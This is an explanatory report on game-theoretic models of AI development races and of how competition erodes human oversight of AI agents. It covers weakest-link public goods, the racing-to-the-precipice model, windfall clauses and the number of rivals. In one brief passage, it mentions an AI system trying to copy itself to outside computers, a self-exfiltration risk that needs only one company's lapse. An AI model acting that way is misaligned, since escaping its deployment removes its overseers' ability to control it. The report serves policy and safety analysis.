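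The rule affects how much players can free-ride, or rely on others' contributions instead of making their own. In Varian's total-effort model, only the player with the most to gain relative to its costs contributes. Under the weakest-link rule, a player that cuts its contribution below everyone else's lowers its own protection by the full amount. Hirshleifer therefore concludes that players provide too little of a public good under all three rules, but the shortfall is much milder under weakest link and worse under best shot. He uses this to explain why people are often so unselfish in disasters, when a community's survival may depend on each person doing their duty. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) found strong support for these predictions in the laboratory.

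Researchers have started to apply this framework to AI. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) examines how well it fits, drawing on climate change, nuclear safety and global health. *Collective Action on Artificial Intelligence* (de Neufville, 2021) summarizes a review by de Neufville and Seth Baum that sorts AI problems in three ways. The first is whether individual and group interests align, as they mostly do when developers need a common platform, or diverge, as they can in a race. The second is whether the good is excludable (its provider can restrict who benefits) and rivalrous (one person's use leaves less for others). The third is whether the outcome depends mainly on a single actor, as in best-shot problems, or on many, as in total-effort and weakest-link problems. The difference between total-effort and weakest-link problems matters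 a great deal for policy, because persuading half the firms to supervise their agents achieves a lot in the former and nothing in the latter.

### Which disasters depend on the least supervised system?

A disaster fits the weakest-link rule if many systems could cause it and nobody could contain it afterwards. Someone who wants an AI system's help making a pathogen will look for the provider with the fewest checks. An AI system that tries to copy itself to outside computers needs only one company to fail to notice.

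Other disasters depend only on the leader, because no other system can cause them. The two-player model from LessWrong assumes that the first superintelligence can defeat or prevent any later one, so only the winner's system matters. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, only the more advanced firm adds danger, however careless the other firm is. This assumption is plausible while the lead lasts. Once rivals reach the same capability, any of them could cause the same disaster, unless the leader has used its head start to build a defence that protects everyone, which would make safety a best-shot good.

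Many accidents fit neither pattern. Suppose ten firms run agents that fail independently, and each firm has a 1% chance of causing a disaster if it keeps oversight and a 10% chance if it drops it. The chance of at least one disaster is 9.6% if all ten keep oversight, 17.8% if one drops it, 25.3% if two do and 65.1% if all do. Under a strict weakest-link rule, the first firm to drop oversight would raise the risk to its maximum, and oversight at the other nine would make no difference. In this example their oversight still reduces the risk, so the situation is closer to total effort. The weakest-link rule fits best when something searches for the least guarded system, as a hacker would.

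### A weakest-link game with competition

Suppose each player chooses a level of oversight between 0 and 1. It gains *a* times the lowest level that anyone keeps, and its own oversight costs it *c* times its level in wages and delays. It also loses *k* times the amount by which its level exceeds its rivals' average, because customers move to faster competitors. If its level is below the average, it gains customers instead. Its payoff is therefore:

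*a* × (lowest level) − *c* × (own level) − *k* × (own level − rivals' average)

If everyone keeps the same level, the last term is zero. A player that raises its oversight by a small amount *d* above the common level loses (*c* + *k*)*d* and gains nothing, because the lowest level has not changed. A player that lowers its oversight by *d* gains (*c* + *k*)*d* but loses *ad*, because it is now the weakest link. If *a* is at least *c* + *k*, neither change increases the player's payoff, so every common level from 0 to 1 is a Nash equilibrium. If *a* is smaller, each player gains by lowering its oversight whatever the others do, so zero oversight is the dominant strategy and the only equilibrium.

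Everyone is better off at full oversight than at zero if *a* is larger than *c*. The game is therefore a prisoner's dilemma when *a* lies between *c* and *c* + *k*. For two players choosing between 1 and 0, the payoffs are:

| *a* | *c* | *k* | T | R | P | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 8 | 0 | −5 | Assurance game |
| 10 | 2 | 9 | 9 | 8 | 0 | −11 | Prisoner's dilemma |
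| 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | −1 | 0 | −5 | Deadlock |

The assurance game and the prisoner's dilemma differ only in the competitive pressure *k*. Customers who leave one player go to another, so the *k* terms add up to zero across all players. Competition therefore affects whether players keep the level of oversight that is best for the group, but not what that level is. If banks required the same level of human approval from every supplier, *k* would fall, and full oversight could become an equilibrium without anyone valuing safety more.

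The players so far are identical. Varian finds that when they differ, the one with the lowest benefit relative to its cost determines how reliable the whole system is. Suppose one firm in the assurance game above has *a* = 4 instead of 10. This is less than its oversight cost of 5, so it keeps no oversight. The lowest level is then zero, and the other firms do best to keep none either. Kulveit and colleagues similarly argue that one competitor willing to cede control can eventually force the rest to follow. Adding players with different costs makes it more likely that at least one has unusually high costs. In Varian's model, this makes a weakest-link system less reliable, although adding such players makes a total-effort system more reliable.

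### Why numbers matter

Even if all players are identical and full oversight is an equilibrium, a player may not trust everyone else to keep it. Suppose each rival independently keeps full oversight with probability *q* and otherwise keeps none. With *n* players, the chance that all *n* − 1 rivals keep it is *q*ⁿ⁻¹. Full oversight brings the benefit *a* only in that case, but it reduces the player's payoff by *c* + *k* whatever the rivals do. It therefore raises the player's expected payoff only if *q*ⁿ⁻¹ is larger than (*c* + *k*)/*a*.

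In the assurance game above, *c* + *k* is half of *a*. If each rival is 90% likely to keep oversight, the calculation is:

- With seven players, 0.9 to the sixth power is 0.53, so full oversight is worth 5.3 and costs 5.
- With eight players, 0.9 to the seventh power is 0.48, so it is worth 4.8 and costs 5.

Adding an eighth player turns a good bet into a bad one, even though no player has become less trustworthy. Two players need only 50% confidence in each other, while twenty need more than 96% confidence in every rival. With 99% confidence in every rival, the bet remains good for up to 69 players.

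The calculation assumes that rivals decide independently, which may make large groups look worse than they are. Firms often react to the same news and regulator. If they all kept or dropped oversight together, the chance that everyone kept it would be 90% at any group size. On the other hand, a player that expects its rivals to make the same calculation should lower its estimate of *q*, which makes keeping oversight even less attractive.

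A race that trades away human oversight may also involve many more companies than a race to build AI. Only a few companies develop the most advanced systems, but many use agents based on them, and each decides how closely its staff will check the agents' work. If any one of these users could cause the disaster, trust among the developers wouldn't be enough to prevent it.

### What happened in the laboratory

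The experiments in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, 1990) show how quickly a large group can end up at the worst equilibrium. *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results* (Crawford, 1991) describes them in detail. Students at Texas A&M University, in groups of 14 to 16, each chose an effort from 1 to 7 in every round. Each student earned 60 cents, plus 20 cents times the lowest effort in the group, minus 10 cents times their own effort. They could not communicate, and after each round they learned only the lowest effort.

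If everyone chose 7, each earned $1.30. If everyone chose 1, each earned $0.70. A student who chose 7 when anyone else chose 1 earned $0.10. In the notation above, *a* is 20 cents, *c* is 10 cents and *k* is zero, so effort costs half of what it can earn, as in the seven-player example. If a student in a group of 15 expected the others to choose either 7 or 1, choosing 7 made sense only if the student was about 95% confident that each of them would choose 7.

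| Treatment | Result |
|---|---|
| Large group | 72% at the lowest effort within ten rounds |
| Same group, with effort made free | 84% chose the highest effort at once, 96% by the fifth round |
| Same group, with the cost restored | 84% at the lowest effort within five rounds |
| Pairs with a fixed partner | 90% at the highest effort within seven rounds |
| Pairs with a new partner each round | No clear trend |

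Almost all of the students chose the highest effort when it cost nothing, so they understood the rules. They also had no rival to beat. The large groups failed only because each student had to guess what all the others would do. Five rounds of near-perfect cooperation did not help them once effort cost money again, which is a reason to doubt that a good safety record will by itself sustain oversight.

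The payoff rule mattered as well as group size. In related experiments, the same researchers made payoffs depend on the group's median effort, and groups of nine settled at whatever median they had reached in the first round. Crawford argues that people base their expectations on earlier rounds and adjust. If one person in a large group slips, the lowest effort falls at once and high effort is no longer worthwhile, but the median barely moves. There should therefore be more room for mistakes if disaster depends on typical oversight than if it depends on the least supervised system.

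Harrison and Hirshleifer found little free riding under the weakest-link rule, which seems to contradict these results. But their players moved in sequence, while the students in Texas had to choose at the same time. In Varian's two-player model, the player that moves first knows that the other will match its effort, up to the level that suits both, so only the best equilibrium remains. But Barbieri and Malueg, in *Voluntary Provision of Public Goods with Private Information*, find that even the best weakest-link equilibrium is inefficient if players know only their own costs.

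Companies can talk to each other and to regulators, so the collapse in Texas does not predict what they will do. Varian suggests a legal rule that would help them coordinate. A court sets a standard of care, and after a failure any firm that fell short of it pays the other firm's losses, while firms that met it owe nothing. The rule gives each firm a reason to take at least that much care and lets everyone know which of the many equilibria to expect. Compensating every victim regardless of fault would work less well, because a firm that expects to recover all its losses has no reason to keep its own part of the system safe.

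Firms may respond to a higher standard by taking more risk elsewhere. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models laboratories that divide their computing power between research, safety and customers. If a rule makes every laboratory devote 25% to safety, racing laboratories raise the share for research from 50% to 75%, the most the rule allows. In the calibrated model, the chance of catastrophe falls, but only to about 54%. Laboratories also race faster when safety work becomes more effective, which cancels 26–34% of the gain. Firms that must approve nine in ten of their agents' actions could similarly respond by running more agents.

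### When the losers' systems are dangerous too

A company that comes second in a race rarely switches its systems off. In two models, the loser can also cause a disaster, but their conclusions seem to be opposite.

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models two states that each choose a safety level between 0 and 1. A higher level lowers a state's performance and therefore its chance of winning. In the basic model, the winner's safety level is the probability that no disaster occurs. A state values its own safe win at 1, a disaster at 0 and its rival's safe win at 1 − η, where η is the level of enmity, from 0 (a rival's safe win is as good as one's own) to 1 (it is as bad as a disaster).

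Emery-Xu and colleagues then use a form of the total-effort rule, in which overall safety is γ times the winner's safety level plus (1 − γ) times the loser's, with γ between one half and 1. If neither state knows its own capability or was already choosing full safety, this change multiplies the safety level that each chooses by γ + (1 − γ)(1 − η). With enmity η = 0.9 and equal weights (γ = 0.5), this factor is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55. If both states originally chose a safety level of 80%, they now choose 44%, and the chance of disaster rises from 20% to 56%.

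This is because a state that loses has spent part of its safety effort on protecting its rival's victory, which it values at only 0.1. Emery-Xu and colleagues call this a public-good effect and compare it with air pollution. Since 1985, states have cut sulphur emissions much more than nitrogen oxide emissions, because a state keeps more of the benefit of cutting sulphur. The effect depends on enmity. At η = 0 the factor is 1, and the loser's share doesn't lead any state to cut safety.

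There is also a selection effect. Weaker states tend to invest less in safety because they need the performance to have a chance of winning. Their corner-cutting is harmless if they lose and only the winner's system matters, but it adds to the danger if the loser's system matters too. In simulations with enmity of 0.9 in which the states know each other's capabilities, risk rises steadily with the loser's share. At lower enmity, however, the weakest states become more careful, because even a loser's safety affects an outcome they care about, and the moderately strong states become the most dangerous.

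The extended model from LessWrong gives a more hopeful result. The second player to drop oversight adds to a risk that it also bears, so at high risk the game can become harmony, where keeping oversight is best whatever the rival does. Suppose each system without oversight has an independent 20% chance of causing a disaster. The risk is then 20% with one such system and 36% with two. With the earlier payoffs of 10 for winning, −10 for losing and −90 for disaster, a player whose rival has dropped oversight expects −32.4 from dropping it too and −26 from keeping it. When only the winner's system could cause a disaster, dropping it too was better, at −18 compared with −26.

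The two models differ partly in how they include the loser's risk. Emery-Xu and colleagues keep the weights at a total of 1, so giving the loser more influence gives the winner less, and each state controls a smaller share of its own safety. The LessWrong model adds the loser's risk to the winner's. The same change can be made to the first model by assuming that a disaster occurs unless both systems are safe, so the chance of avoiding one is the product of the two safety levels. When neither state knows its capability, the factor becomes 2 − η, which is 1.1 at enmity of 0.9, and both states raise their safety from 80% to 88%. The chance of disaster still rises, to about 23%, because two systems can fail, but that is far below 56%. There is also a second equilibrium in which both states choose zero safety, since safety is worthless if the other system is certain to fail.

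Enmity explains much of the remaining difference. In the LessWrong example, losing is 20 points worse than winning and disaster is 100 points worse, which corresponds to enmity of only 0.2. Suppose a player's rival has dropped oversight and each system without oversight carries an independent risk *p*. On the scale from 0 to 1, the player gets (1 − *p*)²(1 − η/2) by dropping oversight too and (1 − *p*)(1 − η) by keeping it. Keeping it is better when *p* is above η/(2 − η), which is 11% at enmity of 0.2 and 82% at 0.9. Restraint also works better in the LessWrong model because a player that keeps oversight adds no risk, whereas the states in the other model always race and can only make their systems safer. The LessWrong players are also equally capable, so neither has a laggard's extra reason to cut corners.

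For firms that use AI agents, adding the risks together seems more realistic than dividing a fixed total between them, because each firm's agents can fail whether or not it wins the most customers. Losing business is also usually much less bad for a firm than a disaster that destroys the payment network. Both points support the hopeful result, as long as the firm would bear the loss. If it can lose at most 10 before it goes bankrupt, losing to a rival is as bad for it as the disaster, so its enmity is 1 and keeping oversight after its rival has dropped it isn't worthwhile at any level of risk.

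## What does the racing-to-the-precipice model show?

The racing-to-the-precipice model shows that teams can accept a high risk of a disaster they all fear, and it gives a formula for that risk. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman set out the model at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), which the journal *AI & Society* published in 2016. The idea of enmity comes from this model. Unlike the two-by-two tables, the model allows teams to cut safety effort by a little or a lot.

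### The rules of the race

In the model, *n* teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely. Each team also chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (all of them). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

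Payoffs are on the same scale as in Emery-Xu and colleagues' model. Winning with safety *s* is worth *s*, and losing to a rival with safety *s* is worth (1 − *e*)*s*, where *e* is enmity.

The parameter μ measures how large differences in capability are relative to the performance lost to safety. A team that goes from full safety to none adds exactly 1 to its score. With two teams and μ = 1, that is enough to beat any rival that keeps full safety. With μ = 10, dropping safety raises the team's chance of beating such a rival only from 50% to 59.5%. So the larger μ is, the more the race depends on skill rather than willingness to take risks.

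### When nobody knows who is ahead

In the simplest case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. This is plausible because, as Armstrong and colleagues pointed out in 2013, researchers know what money and knowledge they have but not how hard AI is to build or which approach will work. Since all the teams have the same information, we can look for an equilibrium in which they choose the same *s* and each wins with probability 1/*n*.

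Suppose one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε.

- Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth *s* − (1 − *e*)*s* = *es* more than losing, so the team gains ε*es*/μ.
- Its AI is more likely to cause a disaster, by ε. This only costs the team something if it would have won anyway, which has probability 1/*n*, so it loses ε/*n*.

In equilibrium the gain equals the loss, which gives *s* = μ/(*en*). If this value exceeds 1, every team keeps full safety. More rivals mean less safety, since *n* is in the denominator.

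With two teams and an enmity of 1, safety is μ/2, so the chance of a disaster is 50% at μ = 1 and zero at μ = 2.

When μ = 1, teams settle at one half because the gain from cutting safety further would no longer exceed the loss. If both teams start at 80% safety, a cut of one percentage point raises a team's chance of winning by about one point. A win is worth 0.8, so the higher chance of winning adds 0.008 to the team's expected payoff, while the lower safety subtracts only 0.005. At 50%, the gain and the loss are both 0.005. At 30%, the team would gain 0.003 from the cut and still lose 0.005, so it would rather add safety. Teams stop short of zero safety because a more dangerous win is worth less. *Superintelligence 28*, a set of reading-group notes on Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, makes the same point: a team with no precautions would be taking over a worthless world.

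Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams might reduce safety in steps, each cutting a little in response to the others. If two teams start at full safety and take turns choosing their best response, they choose safety levels of 82%, 70%, 62%, 57% and so on towards 50%. Each team's expected payoff falls from 0.5 when both keep full safety to 0.25.

The size of the safety cut the teams can make determines which of the five games they are playing. The next table uses the same race (two teams, μ = 1, enmity 1) but allows only two levels of safety.

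| Levels allowed | T | R | P | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% or 80% | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.32 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 100% or 50% | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.13 | Assurance game |

If its rival keeps full safety, a team gains from a small cut in safety but not from a large one. This matters for human oversight because firms rarely remove human approval for all actions at once. They exempt one kind of action, then another, and each exemption can benefit the firm even though no firm would have chosen to make the whole change at once. Hendrycks and colleagues' "erosion of control" is this kind of process.

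It also helps to explain a disagreement between models. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a state can only pause, with full safety, or race, with 85% safety. They find two outcomes that Armstrong and colleagues do not: a trust game, and a race in which the leader pauses while the laggard races. They attribute this partly to the coarser choice and partly to letting the loss from a disaster exceed the value of winning. But enmity already allows for such disasters. If a safe win is worth 1, a rival's safe win 1 − *W* and a disaster −*C*, then enmity is *W*/(1 + *C*). If the winner takes everything and the loss from a disaster is four times the value of a win, enmity is 0.2. The coarser choice therefore probably explains more of the difference.

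### What μ and enmity do

The table gives the equilibrium safety level for two teams that know nobody's capability.

| μ | Enmity 1 | Enmity 0.5 | Enmity 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5% | 10% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 50% | 100% |
| 1 | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

As μ approaches 0, safety approaches 0 at any enmity above zero, because the teams are then about equally capable and a team that cuts safety even slightly moves ahead of the rest. Safety rises as enmity falls, and it is full once enmity is at or below μ/*n*. Halving enmity has the same effect as doubling μ.

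Armstrong and colleagues think there is little anyone can do about μ, because it depends on the technology, although funders could favour research in which skimping on safety brings little advantage. μ may be easier to change when the safety measure is human oversight. Since μ is measured relative to what a team gives up for full safety, a tool that halves the time people need to check an agent's work doubles μ. In a comment in *Superintelligence 28*, AI policy researcher Miles Brundage doubts that safety and capability always conflict. Customers may reward careful companies, and an AI system that works closely with people may need to be safe to work well. If checking an agent's work also improves it, some oversight requires no sacrifice in performance, and the race only affects the rest.

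A team's enmity depends on who its rival is. In the comments on *AI arms race*, a LessWrong post about the model, one participant remarked that coming second in a nuclear arms race is not so bad. Another asked whether he would feel the same if Hitler had taken his nuclear programme more seriously.

Enmity also depends on how bad the disaster is. It was 0.2 in the earlier example from LessWrong, and it would be 0.1 if the disaster were worth −190 instead of −90. With two teams and μ = 0.2, that change raises safety from 50% to 100%. A worse disaster always makes teams more careful, unless they already keep full safety, because every cut in safety makes a team's own victory more dangerous. In the two-by-two game, the value of the disaster cancelled out.

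### When each team knows its own capability

If each team knows its own capability, *x*, but not its rivals', more capable teams choose more safety in equilibrium but still get higher scores. A team therefore wins if all its rivals are less capable, which has probability (*x*/μ)ⁿ⁻¹.

Let safety be a fixed fraction *k* of capability. Scores are then (1 − *k*)*x*, which puts them closer together than the capabilities. By cutting its safety by ε, a team can overtake rivals that are up to ε/(1 − *k*) more capable. This raises its chance of winning by ε(*n* − 1)*x*ⁿ⁻²/((1 − *k*)μⁿ⁻¹), and each extra win is worth *es*, or *ekx*. The cost is ε times the chance that the team would have won anyway. When the gain equals the cost, all the powers of *x* and μ cancel, which leaves:

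*ek*(*n* − 1)/(1 − *k*) = 1

Solving for *k* gives 1/(*en* − *e* + 1), so the rule is *s* = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), up to a maximum of 1.

With two teams and an enmity of 1, each team's safety is half its capability, up to full safety at a capability of 2. A team with capability 1 keeps 50% of full safety, and a team with capability 0.4 keeps 20%. The weakest teams take the most risk, as in Emery-Xu and colleagues' model.

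The number μ no longer appears in the rule, but it still affects the danger because it determines how capable the winner is likely to be. At μ = 1, the winner's capability averages two-thirds, so its safety averages one-third and the chance of disaster is two-thirds, compared with one half when neither team knew its own capability. If every team knows every team's capability, the most capable team wins, and its safety equals its lead over the second team divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

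### Lowering enmity with a windfall clause

Armstrong and colleagues suggest several ways to reduce enmity, such as building trust, sharing discoveries, merging projects and agreeing on common aims. O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020), in *The Windfall Clause*, made a more specific proposal that AI firms sign a binding commitment to donate a large part of any extreme profits, such as those above 1% of the world's economic output. They mainly wanted to spread the benefits of AI and help people who lose their jobs to it. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, added the clause to the racing model and found that it could also make the race safer.

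Suppose two firms with an enmity of 1 each promise to donate half of the prize if they win, and each values a donated dollar, whoever donates it, at 80% of a dollar it keeps. If there is no disaster, the winner gets 0.5 from the half it keeps and 0.4 from the half it donates, while the loser gets only the 0.4 from the donation. The gap between winning and losing is now 0.5 out of the winner's 0.9, so enmity falls from 1 to 0.56. If μ = 1 and neither firm knows its capability, safety rises from 50% to 90%. Each firm's expected payoff rises from 0.25 to 0.59, because a disaster, which would leave both with nothing, is much less likely.

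In general, if firms pledge a share τ of the prize and regard the donation as *d* times as bad as a disaster (*d* = 0.2 in the example), the clause multiplies enmity by (1 − τ)/(1 − τ*d*). Bova and colleagues mostly study races in which all capabilities are public. In their standard case, with two firms, μ = 2 and an enmity of 0.5, the firms do better by pledging the entire prize than by pledging nothing if *d* is at most about 0.4. Firms gain more from the clause when the race is more dangerous.

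A firm that knows it is ahead may also want to sign. If it would otherwise keep 50% safety, and *d* is 0.2, a pledge of 56% of the prize is enough for full safety, and the leader's expected payoff rises from 0.5 to 0.89. Bova and colleagues conclude that firms would rarely want to abandon a clause halfway through the race. Enforcing it at the end is a bigger problem, since a company with windfall profits might be powerful enough to obstruct the courts meant to make it pay. Their clause also takes effect only when every competitor has signed.

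The calculation assumes that the winner and the loser value the donation equally. *A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics* objects that the clause would mainly benefit the winning firm's managers and leave them with more power than ordinary corporate governance would. To represent this in the model, suppose that enmity is 0.5, the pledge is one half, and the winner's managers value the donated money as if it were their own while the loser gets no value from it. The winner then gets 1 and the loser 0.25, so the clause raises enmity to 0.75. With μ = 1, safety falls from 100% to 67%. The clause's effect on safety therefore depends on who chooses the causes as well as on how much money they get.

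Companies have shown little interest in the windfall clause itself. AABoyles (2020), in *Will Any Major AI Company Commit to an AI Windfall Clause*, asked forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus whether a company would commit to one by 2025, and no company did. The closest step so far is a smaller pledge by Anthropic. Pollard and Grantham-Philips (2026), in *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans*, report that Anthropic promised in October 2026 to put 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund within the company, if its stockholders agree. They add that Anthropic and OpenAI have yet to settle who will choose the beneficiaries of their plans. If both firms in the example pledged 5% and valued the donations as much as their own profits, safety would rise only from 50% to about 53%.

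Shared ownership could have a similar effect. Bostrom has proposed opening an AI project to investors around the world, and *Open global investment comparisons and critique* reports his argument that wider ownership would give outsiders less reason to compete with the project or undermine it.

### From safety effort to human oversight

To apply the model to the two software firms, let *s* be the share of their agents' consequential actions that staff check, and let *c* be how well each firm would perform if nobody checked anything. The model assumes that a team with no precautions is certain to cause a disaster if it wins, so teams always keep some. Suppose instead that a winner with no oversight has only a 10% chance of causing a disaster, and that this falls steadily to zero at full oversight. With two firms, an enmity of 1 and no knowledge of capabilities, both firms drop oversight completely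 unless μ is above 18, because each cut now adds only a tenth as much risk but gains just as much speed. At an enmity of 0.1, the firms keep some oversight once μ is above 1.8. Firms can therefore drop more oversight when the risk is moderate than when it is extreme, although the resulting chance of disaster is only 10%.

The slightest lead also wins everything in the model. That may be right for a race to superintelligence, but software firms have many customers, most of whom won't leave over a small difference in speed. Roussel and colleagues make the winner less certain. In one version of their model, a lead of 0.1 gives a 73% chance of winning when both states make the same choice, and in a version with more uncertainty it gives 62%. When two equally capable states are in a winner-takes-all race, neither gains by breaking a mutual pause in the first version if a disaster would be at least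 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. In the more uncertain version, 0.76 times is enough. Firms should therefore be more likely to keep oversight where customers are slow to switch than where firms compete for a single large contract.

The assumption that only the winner's safety counts is the one that fits human oversight worst, because the losing firm's agents can also cause a disaster, as in the weakest-link game. In the example with capabilities of 1 and 0.4, the model counts only the stronger firm's 50% chance of disaster. If the weaker firm's agents, with 20% oversight, could independently cause one too, the overall chance would be 90%, assuming both firms kept the same levels of oversight.

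In the model, a disaster is also equally bad for every team. Bova and colleagues note that extinction would fit this assumption, but so would a complete ban on the technology after an accident. A wiped client database would not, because it mostly hurts the firm responsible. In *To regulate or not* (2019), another model of an AI race, the risk falls only on the developer that ignores safety. We can make a similar change here by assuming that the losing firm takes over the whole market if the winner causes a disaster. A firm that cuts corners then risks handing the market to its rival and, as in the payoff tables, this private loss deters it more than a shared one would. With two firms, μ = 1 and an enmity of 1, safety rises from 50% to 75%.

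Finally, teams in the model choose their safety level only once. A commenter on *AI arms race* objects that a laboratory might spend far more on safety if its leaders came to believe that their current work could threaten human survival. Competition can also lead firms to reduce safety. According to *AI Industry Developments Newsletter February 2026* (2026), from the American law firm Cravath, Anthropic announced in February 2026 that it would no longer commit to unilaterally delaying certain potentially dangerous work if it believed it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Firms can change their approval rules even faster, so if one firm loosens its rules, its rivals could follow within days. The cumulative risk also grows for as long as unchecked agents run. If they have a 1% chance of causing a disaster each month, the chance is about 11% over a year and 45% over five years.

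## Do more rivals mean less oversight?

More rivals usually mean less oversight if each new rival reduces the share of the danger that a firm counts as its own. If a firm bears the full risk of its own recklessness however many rivals it has, extra rivals can make it more careful, because a small shortcut is less likely to win a race against many rivals. Models of races for a prize reach opposite conclusions largely because they differ on how much of the risk each firm bears.

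### More teams in the precipice model

When no team in the precipice model knows any team's capability, the chance of a disaster is 1 − μ/(*en*). With an enmity of 1 and μ = 2, the chance is zero with two teams, 33% with three, 50% with four and 60% with five. A team with more rivals expects to lose less by cutting safety, because a more dangerous AI harms the team only in the cases where it would have won anyway. That is one race in two when there are two teams, and one in five when there are five.

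If each team knows its own capability, extra teams can lower the chance of a disaster as well as raise it. At an enmity of 0.5, going from two teams to five raises the chance from 56% to 72% when μ = 1, but lowers it from 2.1% to 0.5% when μ = 6. Armstrong and colleagues explain that the chance can fall because only weak teams take risks in this version, and a weak team rarely wins against many others.

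When μ = 6, for example, a team in a two-team race cuts corners if its capability is below 1.5. The winner is that weak only if both teams are, which happens 6.25% of the time. With five teams, each is less careful and cuts corners if its capability is below 3. Half of all teams fall below 3, but all five are that weak only 3.1% of the time. Even then, the winner's capability is usually close to 3, so it is fairly safe. The reversal starts at a μ of about 3.8, where the risk with two teams has already fallen to 5%, so more teams help only in races that were fairly safe to begin with.

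If every team knows every team's capability, adding teams always increases the danger. The leader's safety depends on its lead, which tends to shrink as teams are added. With an enmity of 1 and μ = 2, the average lead falls from 0.67 with two teams to 0.33 with five, and the chance of a disaster rises from 42% to 67%.

### Splitting an industry into more firms

In the precipice model, safety slows a team down but requires no money. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) instead gives each firm a limited stock of resources to divide between speed and safety. Speed raises the firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while safety delays AGI but lowers the chance of "doom", a disaster that hits everyone.

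Suppose one firm owns all the industry's resources. With no rivals, its only reason to hurry is to enjoy the benefits of AGI sooner. If five firms split the same resources, each can also gain by overtaking the other four. The industry then spends more on speed and less on safety, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to bring doom.

A firm that achieves AGI can expect to gain from it only if the industry is below a critical size. In a larger industry, the firm expects to lose but races anyway. In an invented example, every firm values a safe win at 100, a safe loss at 0 and doom at −300. With few firms and a 20% risk of doom, the winner expects 80 − 60 = 20. If more firms push the risk to 30%, the winner expects 70 − 90 = −20. But a firm that lets a rival win at the same risk expects −90, so it still prefers to win. The critical size is the number of firms at which the risk passes 25%,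 which is also the threshold *W*/(*W* + |*D*|) from the two-by-two game. Above that size, every firm would be better off if nobody built AGI.

The same cancellation produced the suicide region, which Tan uses in *The Suicide Region* to explain why the United States and China speed up despite the danger. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues add that the number of competitors can determine whether an industry ends up there. According to UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three researchers work, the model helps to explain why some AI leaders call for regulation while investing billions in the race. A rule that binds everyone would free them from a race they expect to leave them worse off. But large firms may also welcome rules that are harder for newcomers to meet.

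Giving every firm more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner, but it also makes AGI less likely to bring doom in an industry below the critical size and more likely to in one above it. A firm in a small industry probably spends much of the extra money on safety because it has a valuable win to protect. In a crowded industry, firms are driven by the fear that a rival will get there first, and richer rivals will get there sooner. A government that limits computing power could therefore make AGI safer in a crowded industry and more dangerous in a concentrated one, although it would delay AGI in both.

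Not every new competitor does harm in this model. UChicago Harris reports that a government-sponsored project putting safety before speed could encourage private firms to be more careful too. A firm that convincingly commits to a slower pace has a similar effect on its rivals.

### How much of the pressure comes from the prize?

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* quantifies the reasons to race, using a model of the period between AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, three racing laboratories get through this period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common rule that served their joint interest would lengthen the period to 69 months and cut the chance to 6%.

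The model asks how much danger a month of delay must remove before a laboratory accepts it. The answer for three racing laboratories is 8.3%, measured as a reduction in the danger that accumulates over the whole period. It has three parts:

- **Discounting** accounts for 0.25%. Laboratories prefer to be paid sooner, and this would be true under a common rule as well.
- **The shared hazard** accounts for 0.50%. Each laboratory counts only a third of the danger that its speed creates, so it needs three times as large a reduction to make up for the same loss.
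- **The contest for the prize** accounts for 7.5%. Arriving a month sooner improves a laboratory's odds of leading the market, at the expense of the other two.

The contest for the prize and each laboratory's disregard for some of the danger from its own research multiply each other's effects, so it is hard to say how much of the danger each one causes. In the full race, the laboratories use 50% of their computing power for research to make AI more capable. They would use 0.33% without the contest, or 3.1% if they still competed but each counted all the danger from its own research. Removing the contest first closes 91% of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule, but removing it after the laboratories already count all the danger closes only 39%.

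With more laboratories, the race gets faster:

| Laboratories | Reduction in danger needed to accept a month's delay | Computing power spent on research | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 6% |
| 2 | 5.0% | 11% | 53% |
| 3 | 8.3% | 50% | 75% |
| 4 | 10.6% | 95% | 81% |

In the model, adding laboratories reduces oversight mainly because each one counts a smaller part of the danger: a half with two laboratories, a third with three and a quarter with four. The model assumes that the industry's total danger at a given research share does not depend on the number of laboratories, so each one's part shrinks as others join. Fiercer competition is a small part of the explanation, since a laboratory gains 2.5% by arriving a month sooner when there are two laboratories, 2.75% when there are three and about 2.7% when there are four.

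The result changes if each laboratory's research is equally dangerous however many others there are. With the same prize, each of five laboratories then does exactly as much research as each of two would. The industry's accumulated danger is still two and a half times as large, but only because there are more laboratories.

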